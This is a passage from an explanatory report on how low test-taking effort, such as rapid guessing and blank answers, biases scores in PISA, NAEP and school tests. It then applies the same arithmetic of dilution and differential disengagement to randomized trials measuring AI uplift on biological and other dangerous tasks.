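| Correlation between trying and ability | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | −0.01 |

Even with no correlation, the estimate is a little below 0.24, because models of this kind pull every estimate slightly towards the average. With a correlation of 0.8, most of the gain from leaving out her rapid guesses disappears, because the model has learned that people who guess as much as she does usually know less, and it lowers her estimate to match.

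In simulations with 60 items and 2,000 examinees, Liu and colleagues found that the joint model gave the most accurate ability estimates when effort and ability were highly correlated. It estimated the items' properties as accurately as the effort-moderated model did. The adjustment improves a group average if the correlation is real. It is harder to defend for an individual pupil, since two pupils who gave the same answers on the items they tried would get different scores if one guessed more on the rest.

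Joint models also have practical drawbacks. According to Welling and colleagues, they require heavy computation and large samples, sometimes fail to converge, and depend on assumptions about the distribution of response times. Most practitioners therefore still use thresholds.

### Scoring disengagement as a kind of answer

Bulut and colleagues wanted a model that takes account of how people disengage and runs in free, widely used software. They adapted the nested logit model, which researchers had previously used to study which wrong option people choose, and applied it to the reading test with the 10-second limit. The model works in two stages. In the version that treats only a correct answer at a normal pace as a success, the chance of success for a pupil of ability θ is

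P(success) = e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

If the pupil doesn't succeed, the second stage gives the chance of each other outcome v:

P(v) = [1 − P(success)] × e^(ζ_v + λ_vθ) / Σ_k e^(ζ_k + λ_kθ)

The other outcomes are a rapid guess, an idle answer, and a wrong answer at a normal pace. For each one, ζ sets how common it is and λ sets how its frequency changes with ability. If 20% of weak pupils' failures are rapid guesses, compared with 5% of strong pupils' failures, then a rapid guess is itself a sign of low ability. Effort-moderated scoring, by contrast, ignores rapid guesses.

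One study compared six ways of scoring the same pupils. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and values above 0.95 count as good, ordinary scoring reached 0.914. Counting every disengaged answer as wrong gave 0.930, and the three nested logit versions gave between 0.948 and 0.959. Leaving out rapid and idle answers gave the highest value, 0.998. These values are a weak basis for choosing a method, because each way of scoring changes the data the model has to fit, and leaving out answers that fit poorly is an easy way to improve the fit.

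Bulut and colleagues still prefer the nested logit model, because two of its three versions measured low-ability pupils much more precisely. The gain was largest about 2.5 standard deviations below average, where fewer than 1% of pupils would fall on a bell curve, but it extended up to about one standard deviation below. This could be valuable, because such a test is meant to find weak readers.

But the extra precision comes from treating rapid guesses and idle answers as information about reading ability. If a capable pupil clicks through the test because she is bored, the model underestimates her ability and reports that estimate as more precise. The best-fitting version also counts correct answers as failures if they took too long, so a pupil who chooses the right synonym after 6 seconds gets no credit on an item with a median time of 3 seconds. Bulut and colleagues acknowledge that the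 meaning of "ability" changes with the definition of success. They did not compare the scores with another measure of the pupils' reading, so we can't tell whether the more precise scores were also more accurate.

In this test, the choice of method made little difference to most pupils' scores. Scores from any two methods correlated at 0.89 or higher, because few answers were rapid guesses or idle.

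### Plausible values in large surveys

PISA and similar surveys estimate how groups of students do, and for that they do not need a single best score for each student. They draw several plausible values instead, which are random draws from the range of abilities that fit what is known about the student:

P(θ | answers, background) ∝ P(answers | θ) × P(θ | background)

The first part on the right comes from the student's answers and the item curves. The second is a prediction from background information, such as the student's sex or type of school. If a survey draws 25 values for each student, researchers run their analysis 25 times and average the results. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the measurement is.

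Researchers could correct for rapid guessing in either part of the formula, by adding each student's effort to the background information, which is easy, or by dropping rapid guesses from the answers, as in effort-moderated scoring. Welling and colleagues simulated each correction, and both together, for two groups of 1,000 students taking a 20-item test. The background information classed students as low-effort if they guessed rapidly on at least 10% of items. The table shows the estimated gap between the groups when the true gap was 1.00 standard deviation and 15% of all answers were rapid guesses. "Fixed" means a 5-second threshold for every item, and "visual" means a separate threshold for each type of item, set in the dip between the response times of guesses and real attempts.

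| Correction | Stronger group guesses less | Both guess equally | Stronger group guesses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Effort as background, fixed | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Guesses dropped, fixed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Guesses dropped, visual | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Both, visual | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Adding effort to the background information barely reduced the error. It gives the model a measure of how much a student guessed, but her wrong guesses still count as answers and lower her estimated ability. Dropping them removed most of the error.

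The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice between dropping the guesses and doing both. The fixed threshold caught as few as 72% of rapid guesses in some conditions, and the missed guesses made the estimated gap too small. The visual thresholds always caught at least 89%, and the estimated gap was slightly too large. With only 5% rapid guessing and a true gap of half a standard deviation, even the uncorrected estimate was off by no more than 0.04.

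Welling and colleagues also tried the methods on 478 current and former university students in Germany, who took a reading test online without supervision. The gap in scores between students of medicine or arts and students of sports or engineering was 0.66 standard deviations without correction and 0.59 to 0.64 with it. Each estimate had a margin of error of more than 0.2, so the sample was too small to show which method was best. About a third of the answers flagged as rapid guesses were right, whereas random clicking would get 25% right. Some of these answers may have been quick but real attempts, or the guessers may have happened to favour correct options.

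### Too few answers, or too little of the subject

All the corrections that drop rapid guesses need enough genuine answers. If the examinee who gets 70% right tries on only 8 of the 40 items, her estimate still averages about 0.24, but its standard error is 0.53. The 95% confidence interval runs from about the 21st percentile to the 90th, which is too wide to help a teacher decide whether she needs help. Many such students can still contribute to a group average, because their errors largely cancel out, if their few genuine answers are a fair sample of what they know.

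The remaining answers may also cover only part of the subject. Suppose half of a mathematics test is short algebra items and the other half is geometry items with long descriptions. An examinee who clicks past the long items gets a score based on algebra alone, but it is still reported as a mathematics score. The standard error doesn't reflect this, because it depends on how many answers remain and how informative they are, and the model assumes that all the items measure the same ability.

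Wise and Kingsbury therefore recommend that a testing program set a minimum number of genuine answers, with enough coverage of the content, before it reports a score. They don't propose a number, and the right one depends on how the score will be used. A program that only checks whether a pupil is far below grade level can accept a wider margin of error than one that measures her progress since the autumn, because a typical year's growth may be smaller than the error.

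## How much low effort changes results in PISA, NAEP and school tests

A testing program needs corrections like these only if low effort changes the results it reports. People often confuse three questions about low effort: how common rapid guessing is, how much it lowers average scores, and how much it changes comparisons between countries or groups. The amount of rapid guessing on a test doesn't determine whether the test ranks universities correctly.

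### How common rapid guessing is

In *To What Degree Does Rapid Guessing Distort Aggregated Test Scores*, Rios, Deng and Ihlenfeldt (2022) combined 25 studies that used response times to identify rapid guesses on low-stakes tests. On average, 28% of examinees guessed rapidly at least once. The table compares the average share of rapid guesses in these studies with the share on three individual tests.

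| Test | Answers classed as rapid guesses |
|---|---|
| Average of the 25 studies, all led from American institutions | 6.9% |
| PISA 2018 science, 71 countries | about 5% |
| NAEP mathematics on computer, grade 8, 2011 | 1.1% |
| A commercial test used to compare institutions | 1% |

Some of this variation comes from the thresholds. In the 25 studies, researchers who used a fixed number of seconds classed 2.7% of answers as rapid guesses, while those who used a percentile of the response times classed 6.2%. The NAEP figure comes from a trial of computer-based testing with about 8,400 pupils, in which researchers set thresholds of 5, 10 or 20 seconds based on the response times and the accuracy of fast answers. With thresholds at 10% of the average response time, the figure would have been 0.3%.

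About 85% of the NAEP pupils never guessed rapidly, and fewer than 1% did so on more than a fifth of the items. The test had time limits, so some of the pupils who guessed rapidly may have been rushing to finish. Some pupils were also randomly assigned an easy, medium or hard second half, regardless of their first-half results. Among those who did badly in the first half, 1.5% of pupils with the easy items guessed rapidly on more than a fifth of the test, compared with 2.6% with the medium items and 2.8% with the hard ones. Harder items led more weak pupils to guess rapidly, either because they gave up or because they ran short of time.

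Rapid guessing is more common in PISA and varies more. Over half of the students who took the 2018 science test guessed rapidly at least once, on about one item in ten. In the reading test from the same year, Avvisati, Buchholz and colleagues (2024, *Item characteristics and test-taker disengagement in PISA*) found rapid guessing mainly on simple multiple-choice questions. Some students also quit the test partway through, more often when they had to match items or click on part of an image. Both behaviors were more common with long, complex texts.

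Politis' *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus* reports, citing the OECD, that 24.9% of reading responses in Cyprus were rushed. That is several times the rates in the table, but the OECD may define rushed answers more broadly than a strict rapid-guessing threshold would.

### How far average scores fall

The formula for one examinee's shortfall, r(p − g), also gives the expected fall in a group's average. If 7% of answers are rapid guesses (r) and people get 60% right when trying (p) and 25% when guessing (g), the average falls by 0.07 × 0.35, or about 2.5 percentage points. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points, that is 0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations.

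Rios and colleagues found that removing rapid guesses changed scores by an average of 0.13 standard deviations across 100 estimates from 20 studies, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.18. The difference was 0.16 larger when researchers removed whole examinees than when they removed single answers. Since 38 of the 100 estimates came from removing examinees, the average would be roughly 0.23 for those and 0.07 for the others.

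Rios and colleagues suggest that the guessers may have known less than everyone else. If so, the smaller figure is probably closer to the true effect of rapid guessing alone. That figure leaves out the loss from slower kinds of disengagement.

The loss was also 0.08 standard deviations larger on tests outside science, technology and mathematics. This surprised Rios and colleagues, because students report less effort on science and mathematics tests. The other tests may have been easier, in which case each guess would have lowered students' scores more. Rios and colleagues could not check this because few of the original studies reported how difficult their tests were.

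These losses are much smaller than the 0.59 standard deviations in the synthesis by Wise and DeMars. Rios and colleagues say people often miscite that figure as the loss to expect from low effort. By their account, it compares groups who took the same test with high and low stakes, so it measures the effect of the stakes rather than how much rapid guessing lowers scores on an ordinary low-stakes test.

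In the NAEP mathematics trial, pupils answered 57.6% of questions correctly when they tried and 20.7% when they guessed rapidly. Rapid guesses made up 1.1% of answers, so they lowered the average by only about 0.4 percentage points. Paying 12th-graders for correct answers on the NAEP reading test raised scores by much more, about an eighth of a standard deviation. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in grade and subject. Payment can also lead students to reread a passage or keep working on a hard question, which a count of rapid guesses would not detect.

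Evidence from Chicago also suggests that low effort can reduce accuracy more than the number of questions attempted. Akyol, Krishna and Wang (2018), in *Taking PISA Seriously*, describe Jacob's 2005 study of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills there. After the test became high-stakes, pupils answered 1 to 1.5 percentage points more of the questions, and the share of their answers that were correct rose by 4 to 5 points. Some of the gain may have come from learning more, because schools and pupils had a reason to prepare.

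### Even and uneven disengagement

A fall in the average does not necessarily change a comparison between groups. Suppose group A would get 70% of questions right if they tried, group B would get 60%, and rapid guesses are right 25% of the time.

| Share of answers that are rapid guesses | Group A | Group B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either group | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 10% in both groups | 65.5% | 56.5% | 9 points |
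| 10% in A only | 65.5% | 60% | 5.5 points |
| 10% in B only | 70% | 56.5% | 13.5 points |
| 30% in A only | 56.5% | 60% | −3.5 points |

If both groups guess on the same share r of the items, the chance of a lucky guess cancels out and the measured gap is (1 − r) times the true one. A 10% rate lowers both averages by several points but takes only one point off a 10-point gap. If only one group guesses, the gap changes by that group's full loss, so it can halve, grow or reverse.

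The same arithmetic applies to an uplift trial if group A is the treatment arm and group B the control arm. A trial with a lot of disengagement in both arms could still show correctly which arm did better, while one with less disengagement, all of it in one arm, could get the answer badly wrong. The overall rate of disengagement is therefore a poor guide to how far researchers can trust the comparison.

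### The dispute over PISA rankings

Researchers disagree about how much low effort changes country rankings. Michaelides, Ivanova and Avraam, in *Psychological Test and Assessment Modeling* (2024), used two methods to identify students who guessed rapidly in PISA 2015, removed them from the data, and recalculated the averages in science, mathematics and reading. Every country's average rose, but the rankings barely changed, except for a few countries in science and reading under the methods that flagged more answers. In *Test-Taking Effort in International Large-Scale Assessments*, Michaelides describes rapid guessing as generally uncommon in the 59 jurisdictions he studied, though it varied between them.

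Akyol and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion from the same year's science test, estimating that a country could rise by up to 15 places if its students took the test seriously. They used data from the 58 countries and economies that took it on computer. They classed 26% of students as not serious, and the share ranged from 14% in Korea to 67% in Brazil. Education Week (2018) put the American share at about 23%.

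Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as low effort. Akyol and colleagues counted students who answered too fast, but also students who left questions blank with more than five minutes remaining. A student was not serious if she met any of four conditions:

- She left at least one multiple-choice question unanswered at the end, after opening it.
- She skipped at least two multiple-choice questions earlier in the test.
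- She never opened three or more questions.
- She answered at least three questions too fast and got fewer of those right than of her other answers.

The comparison in the last condition keeps able students who work quickly from being classed as making low effort. The conditions on blank answers make sense because PISA has no penalty for guessing and few students were short of time. On average, students had more than 15 minutes left.

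Blank answers turned out to be much more common than fast ones, as the table shows for some of the countries.

| | Science questions left blank | Questions answered too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 27.9% | 0.2% |
| Dominican Republic | 24.1% | 0.6% |
| Portugal | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| United States | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Korea | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Netherlands | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| All 58 | 8.1% | 1.5% |

Brazil had the smallest share of fast answers and the Netherlands had the largest. By response times alone, Brazilian students would look the most engaged, although they left more than a quarter of the test blank. A filter that removes rapid guessers would therefore remove hardly any Brazilian students.

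### Blank answers and the 15 places

Akyol and colleagues corrected the scores by imputation, or filling in missing data with predictions. They discarded blanks and careless fast answers, then estimated each student's chance of getting those questions right. They based the estimates on the student's other answers and background, and on the results of similar students who had the same questions in the same order.

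The 15 places come from comparing the imputed scores with scores that count every blank as wrong. PISA ignores blanks at the end of a session, which already makes most of the correction that imputation would make. Suppose a student answers the first 25 of 31 questions, gets 15 right and leaves the last six blank. She scores 48% if the blanks count as wrong and 60% under PISA's rule. If imputation predicts that she would have got 60% of the last six right, her imputed score is also 60%.

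The estimate also assumes, as Gneezy and colleagues did for the United States, that students in only one country start trying. The next table shows how many countries' ranks clearly change under different assumptions. A change is clear if the margins of error for the old and new ranks do not overlap.

| Who starts trying | How blanks count before the correction | Ranks that clearly change |
|---|---|---|
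| One country at a time | All wrong | 24 of 58 |
| One country at a time | Blanks at the end ignored, as in PISA | 1 of 58 |
| Every country | All wrong | 3 of 58 |

Under PISA's rule, the largest rise is 7 places instead of 15. The results of Akyol and colleagues and of Michaelides and colleagues therefore disagree much less than their headline findings suggest. Both imply that PISA's published rankings would change little if students everywhere tried. Akyol and colleagues also show how a government could exploit the rules by telling its students to spend as long as they like on the early questions and stop when they are tired.

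Scores can change a lot even when ranks change little. Imputation raised Brazil's score by 29 points, or 0.29 standard deviations on the PISA scale, but moved it only from 56th to 51st. Singapore came first under every assumption because it was 17 points ahead of the next country. Countries in the middle were closer together, so a small correction could move them several places. Portugal would gain 15 places if only its own students started trying. Ireland would fall from 18th to 31st if students in every other country tried and its own did not.

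Imputation probably overcorrects. It assumes that a student who skips a question would do as well on it as a similar student who answers it, but students skip hard questions more often, and some skip questions because they can't do them. About a quarter of the total correction came from students whom Akyol and colleagues had classed as serious. That quarter included corrections for blank written answers, which their criteria mostly don't count against a student because there is little point in guessing on those questions.

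The timing data add some uncertainty. Michaelides, Ivanova and Nicolaou report in *The relationship between response-time effort and accuracy in PISA Science multiple-choice items* that a more accurate set of PISA 2015 response times became available in 2020. These numbers come from the 2019 version of the paper by Akyol and colleagues, so its measures of fast answers and time remaining used the older data. The counts of blanks don't depend on response times, except through the rule that at least five minutes must remain.

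### Why the share of students matters less than it seems

Akyol and colleagues also asked why some countries would gain so much more than others. For the students who weren't serious, the gain in a country's share of correct answers is

gain = P × E × A

P is the share of students who aren't serious, E is the share of questions they don't take seriously, and A is how much their chance of answering such a question correctly would rise if they took it seriously. If a quarter of students don't take a fifth of their questions seriously, and would gain 40 percentage points on each if they tried, their extra effort would raise the country's average by 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 2 percentage points.

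The Dominican Republic and Russia had similar gains, although the Dominican Republic had many more students who weren't serious. Those students were of low ability, so trying would have brought them fewer correct answers per neglected question than it would have brought Russia's, who were more able.

The revised paper attributes 68% of the variation in gains across countries to P, 26% to E and 6% to A. Akyol and colleagues' first version attributed about half to P and 36% to A. Because the estimates changed so much between versions, they can't settle which factor matters most. But the Russian example shows that counting disengaged students is not enough to estimate how much low effort reduces scores.

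### How much of the difference between countries is effort

PISA 2009 was on paper and recorded no response times, so Zamarro, Hitt and Mendez (2016), in *When Students Don't Care*, measured effort by how much students' accuracy fell over the test and how many questions they skipped or answered carelessly in the accompanying survey. These measures explained 32% to 38% of the variation in scores between countries, but only a small share of the variation between students in the same country.

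The 35% figure reflects a correlation of about 0.6 between countries' survey effort and their scores, which doesn't show that a third of the differences between countries would disappear if everyone tried. Good schools may teach students more science and also get them used to finishing dull tasks. Their students would then score well and complete the survey carefully, even if effort on the day added nothing to the scores. The measure explains only a small share of the variation within countries, where students have more similar schooling, which gives some reason to suspect this. But each student's measure is also noisier than a national average, which could also make the share within countries smaller.

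By contrast, Butler and Adams (2007) found that students' ratings of their own effort were fairly similar across countries, and argued that effort was unlikely to invalidate the comparisons, according to Akyol and colleagues. But self-ratings are hard to compare between countries. Blanks and fast answers are better evidence because they show what students did.

### Small rates and close rankings

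Even when only 1% of responses are rapid guesses, they can affect the ranking of institutions whose results are close. Wise, Setzer and colleagues (2013), in *An investigation of examinee test-taking effort on a large-scale assessment*, found this rate on a commercial low-stakes test. Rapid guessing was low in every demographic group, but it varied with the item's length, its position in the test and whether it came with extra reading.

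This can happen if the guessing is concentrated at some universities. Suppose 100 universities each test the same number of students, and students guess rapidly on 5% of items at 20 of them and never at the other 80. The overall rate is then 1%. If students get 60% right when trying, guessing would lower the average at those 20 universities by 1.75 points. One of them could fall more than 15 places if universities in the middle of the ranking are only a tenth of a point apart.

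Spain's withheld reading results from PISA 2018 are an example of disengagement concentrated in part of a sample. *The importance of test order in external and standardized test results* notes that the Spanish data met PISA's technical standards even though some students had responded in implausible ways.

### Gaps between groups of students

Differences in effort likely affect the measured gap between boys and girls. On the MAP Growth school tests, Wise and Kuhfeld found more rapid guessing among boys than girls, and more in higher grades. *Developing Measures of Engagement in PISA* (2022), an OECD working paper, also found that boys were more likely to be disengaged.

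In PISA 2015, adjusting for effort widened boys' lead over girls in mathematics in 50 of 55 countries and in science in 45, by up to 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.40 in science. In reading, where girls do better, it narrowed their lead by up to 0.39. These maximum changes are large compared with the average loss of 0.13 that Rios and colleagues found. Like the estimates by Zamarro and colleagues, they may include the effects of other factors correlated with effort.

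A 2016 study by Azmat and others, cited by Akyol and colleagues, found that women did better than men on low-stakes exams and that this advantage disappeared as the stakes rose. Men may try harder when the result counts. But the gap would also close if high stakes made women more anxious and lowered their scores, so the pattern alone does not show that the low-stakes results understate what men know.

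Whether girls or boys look more engaged can also depend on the measure. In the data from Akyol and colleagues, girls were 1.5 percentage points less likely than similar boys to skip questions or answer them carelessly, but 2.1 points more likely to leave several questions unopened. Girls would therefore look more engaged in a comparison of response times alone than in one that also counted students who stopped early.

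Results seem to conflict on whether rich or poor students are more disengaged. The OECD working paper found more disengagement among disadvantaged students and those with an immigrant background, while Akyol and colleagues found that students from better-off families were more likely to skip questions or answer carelessly. The findings probably differ because Akyol and colleagues compared students with the same mathematics score. Weaker students are more often disengaged, and disadvantaged students have lower scores on average, so they can be more disengaged overall even if they are slightly less disengaged than better-off students with the same score.

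The mathematics and science scores also come from the same session, so some students who appear weak may be disengaged, which would exaggerate the link between low ability and low effort.

### Changes from one test to the next

Comparing scores from two years means comparing two groups of students, which is misleading if one group tried less. The OECD (2026) reported sharp falls in reading and mathematics scores across its member countries in PISA 2025. Students also rated their own effort lower than in 2018.

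If the share of answers that were rapid guesses rose from 5% to 10% between two tests, and students got 60% right when trying and 25% when guessing, the average score would fall by 1.75 percentage points. That is about 0.1 standard deviations, or roughly 10 points on the PISA scale, and it would look like a decline in learning. But the fall in self-rated effort doesn't show that rapid guessing rose.

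Low effort could also change the gap between groups of students over time. The science gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed between 2022 and 2025, and the OECD says this was largely because advantaged students did worse. Their scores would fall if they knew less, but also if they cared less about the test. Comparing each group's unanswered questions and response times in both years would help to separate the two explanations.

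PISA's large sample does not prevent this kind of error. The students who took the test represent around 33 million 15-year-olds, or about 43 for each student tested, according to OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann at the *International launch of PISA 2025* (Cormann, 2026). Testing more students reduces the random error in a country's average but not the error from students who don't try, because the additional students are just as likely to be disengaged.

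## How disengaged participants change the measured effect of AI assistance

The size and direction of the error that disengagement causes in an uplift trial depend on how many participants disengage in each arm and how often disengaged participants succeed anyway. Recruiting more people does not remove this error.

Suppose a share d of the participants in each arm is disengaged. Engaged participants succeed with probability p₀ without AI and p₁ with it. Disengaged participants succeed with probability q in both arms, because the ones who have AI access make no use of it. The two arms then have these success rates:

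control arm = (1 − d)p₀ + dq

AI arm = (1 − d)p₁ + dq

Subtracting the first from the second removes dq, which leaves

measured gap = (1 − d)(p₁ − p₀)

If 30% of participants in each group are disengaged, the measured gap between the groups is only 70% of the gap among the people who tried. This shrinkage is called dilution. The same arithmetic applies when two groups of students guess rapidly on equal shares of a test, except that the share is of answers rather than people.

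### Tasks that nobody passes by luck

Disengaged people almost never succeed at tasks such as getting a program to run, so their success rate, q, is close to zero. The table shows a trial in which 30% of each arm is disengaged and AI raises the success rate of engaged participants from 10% to 25%.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged participants | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
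| Everyone in the trial | 7% | 17.5% | 10.5 points | 2.5 |

The gap shrinks by nearly a third. The ratio stays at 2.5 because disengagement multiplies both success rates by 0.7.

A smaller gap is harder to tell apart from chance. Researchers usually want a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of participants needed in each arm is about

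n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The trial needs about 97 people per arm if everyone tries and 149 if 30% do not. If a team recruits only 97 per arm and 30% do not try, it has a 62% chance of detecting the effect.

Many uplift trials are smaller than that. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials on chemical and biological risks, including ones with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials in biology, software, medicine and other fields, and the median trial they discussed had 110 participants. With 55 people in each arm, a trial would detect the effect in the table 56% of the time if everyone tried, and 40% of the time if 30% of participants were disengaged.

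*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such a description could reveal, for example, that three of ten participants had stopped working, which a success rate hides. But it can't measure how much more often people succeed with AI, and a study with only a handful of participants gives a poor estimate of how common giving up is.

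### Tasks that people can pass without trying

The next table is for a five-option multiple-choice test on which AI raises engaged participants' accuracy from 40% to 60%. Thirty percent of participants are disengaged and click at random.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged participants | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| Everyone in the trial | 34% | 48% | 14 points | 1.41 |

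The gap between the two arms' scores shrinks by the same 30% as before, but the ratio between them now falls too, because lucky guesses add six points to both arms, which is a larger proportional increase for the lower-scoring arm. The same would happen with a graded written plan if a careless answer still earned some marks.

Disengagement also increases the number of participants needed here, doubling it from about 94 to 190 per arm if each person answers a single question. When success was rare, the number rose by only about half, because disengagement pushed success rates closer to zero, where they vary less by chance.

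Whether developers look at the difference or the ratio between the two groups' success rates affects how much disengagement can mislead them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. One of its invented examples treats a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices as one sign of elevated risk. If AI raised engaged novices' success by 40 points, but 30% of each group disengaged and failed, the trial would measure a gain of 28 points, just under that threshold. A rule based on the ratio would be safer in that case, but ratios are unstable when few people succeed. If two of 75 controls succeed instead of four, the ratio doubles.

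### Dilution in an eight-week laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol.

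The researchers analysed the results in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compared all participants by the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they then did. The per-protocol analysis compared only participants who met set conditions, mainly attending at least 35 sessions. The table gives the success rates for growing cells, the task with the clearest difference between the arms.

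| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as randomized | 55.3% | 68.8% | about 14 points | 1.25 |
| Per protocol | 62.5% | 79.7% | about 17 points | 1.28 |

These numbers fit the dilution formula well. The per-protocol analysis left out 12 of the 76 controls and 13 of the 77 people with AI, about a sixth of each arm. The counts imply that two of the excluded people in each arm succeeded at growing cells. With d and q both at about 16%, the formula predicts a gap of roughly 14 points in the whole trial, which is what Hong and colleagues found, and the ratio was nearly the same in both analyses.

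The p-value was 0.059 for the whole trial and 0.025 for the per-protocol group, so only the per-protocol result fell below the usual 0.05 threshold. That result is not necessarily the correct one, because attendance is only a rough measure of effort. People may miss sessions because of illness, and they can also idle through all 39. The people who stayed may also differ between the arms in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

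Dilution by disengaged participants can't explain the trial's main result. Hong and colleagues forecast that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the three core tasks, and only 6.6% and 5.2% did. If the forecasts were right for people who tried, 65% of controls and 87% of the AI arm would have had to give up. But five in six participants attended nearly every session. The researchers think the tasks were much harder for novices than expert judgment and pilot tests had suggested. Very hard tasks weaken a trial in much the same way as disengagement, by leaving too few successes to compare.

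### When AI access keeps people working

So far we have assumed that the two arms have equal shares of disengaged participants, but AI access can change who keeps going. When disengagement is more common in one arm than in the other, it is called differential disengagement.

Suppose that half of engaged participants succeed whether or not they have AI, but 40% of controls find the task discouraging, give up and fail, while only 10% of the AI arm do. The control arm's success rate is 0.6 × 50% = 30%, and the AI arm's is 0.9 × 50% = 45%. The measured effect is 15 points, as large as the gap among engaged participants in the first example, even though AI adds nothing to what engaged people can do here.

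If d₀ is the disengaged share in the control arm and d₁ the share in the AI arm, the measured gap has two parts:

measured gap = (1 − d₁)(p₁ − p₀) + (d₀ − d₁)(p₀ − q)

The first part is the diluted gain among people who try. The second is the gain from keeping more people trying, which is the extra share who keep trying multiplied by how much trying improves their chances. In this example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 percentage points. With 160 people per arm, the trial would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

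The second part can also hide a real gain. Suppose AI raises engaged participants' success rate from 50% to 60%, but 30% of the AI arm disengage, compared with 10% of controls. Suppose also that all disengaged participants fail, which could happen in the AI arm if they paste in the system's output on a task where unchecked output always fails. The AI arm then scores 42% and the control arm 45%, so AI appears to do slight harm.

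Disengaged participants can also inflate the measured effect by pasting the AI's answers without reading them. If the AI alone answers 60% of multiple-choice questions correctly, a disengaged participant who copies its answers scores 60%, while a disengaged control who clicks at random scores 20%. In the earlier multiple-choice example, this would raise the AI arm's score from 48% to 60% and the measured gap from 14 points to 26, more than the 20 points among people who tried. Part of that gap would reflect how well the AI does alone rather than improvement in the participants' own work.

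In the laboratory trial, AI access seems to have made people readier to start. More people in the AI arm began the tasks, and a larger share of that arm completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On the DNA-assembly task, people with AI first requested materials sooner than controls did, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. This suggests that AI made people quicker to act but not better informed.

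The evidence for a difference in effort is weak, however. Roughly equal shares of the two arms met the attendance rule, and participants in both rated their effort and frustration similarly. AI could also have helped people begin by giving them usable instructions, which is help with the task itself. Progress through the 22 steps doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a person who stops at step five may be stuck, bored or both.

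Paskov and colleagues point out that participants usually know whether they have AI access, so the results partly reflect what they expect AI to do. Controls who think the task is hopeless without AI may stop early. According to the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed, researchers have to decide whether such behavior is a distortion to remove or part of how people really use AI.

### Does persistence count as uplift?

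If an AI tutor keeps a student in a programming course she would otherwise have abandoned, and she learns to program, the tutor has helped her. An employer deciding whether to buy an AI system would also want to count the work that people would otherwise have dropped. So the 15-point gap from differential disengagement can be a valid result, because it measures how many more of these people succeed when they have AI.

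Trials on dangerous tasks are usually meant to tell us about people other than the participants. Seven of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed looked in some way at the worst that an attacker could do with AI. A determined attacker would not give up after a discouraging afternoon, so an AI system that only prevents giving up would not improve her chances. It could improve the chances of someone with a passing interest in causing harm, who might well give up without it. The table uses invented rates of giving up for three groups and the same assumption as before, that half of the people who keep trying succeed with or without AI.

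| | Give up without AI | Give up with AI | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined attackers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Paid participants | 40% | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| Casual attackers | 90% | 80% | 5% | 10% |

The trial's result is inaccurate for both kinds of attacker. It overstates the gain for determined attackers, who gain nothing. For casual attackers, AI assistance raises the success rate by 5 points, compared with 15 in the trial, but it doubles that rate, compared with a 1.5-fold increase in the trial. If there are many casual attackers, doubling the number who succeed could matter more than any change in what determined ones can do. Dismissing the persistence effect as an artefact of poor motivation would then be a serious mistake.

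Equal disengagement in both arms makes a trial understate how much AI helps determined attackers. In the first example, AI raised the success rate of people who tried by 15 percentage points, but the trial measured an increase of 10.5. A developer relying on that result would underestimate the danger from these attackers.

Determined people can still gain from AI, but a fixed deadline distorts the measured gain. In the laboratory trial, the AI arm succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. An attacker with no deadline might lose only those six days by working without AI, whereas a participant who needed another week after the trial ended counted as a failure. Some attackers do have limited time because they may run out of money or fear that the police will find them, so a trial's deadline should reflect how long the person of concern could realistically keep going.

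Researchers should therefore decide before a trial which people they want to know about and whether giving up is part of the outcome. These choices help define the estimand, the exact quantity a trial aims to estimate. Hong and colleagues chose theirs in advance and included people who dropped out in the comparison, so their main estimate is the effect of offering AI to these novices, including any effect on whether they keep coming. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the population, task, setting and AI system to which its findings apply. For a dangerous task, the description of the population should include motivation as well as skill, because two novices with the same knowledge may differ most in how long they will persist.

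### Paid participants and motivated attackers

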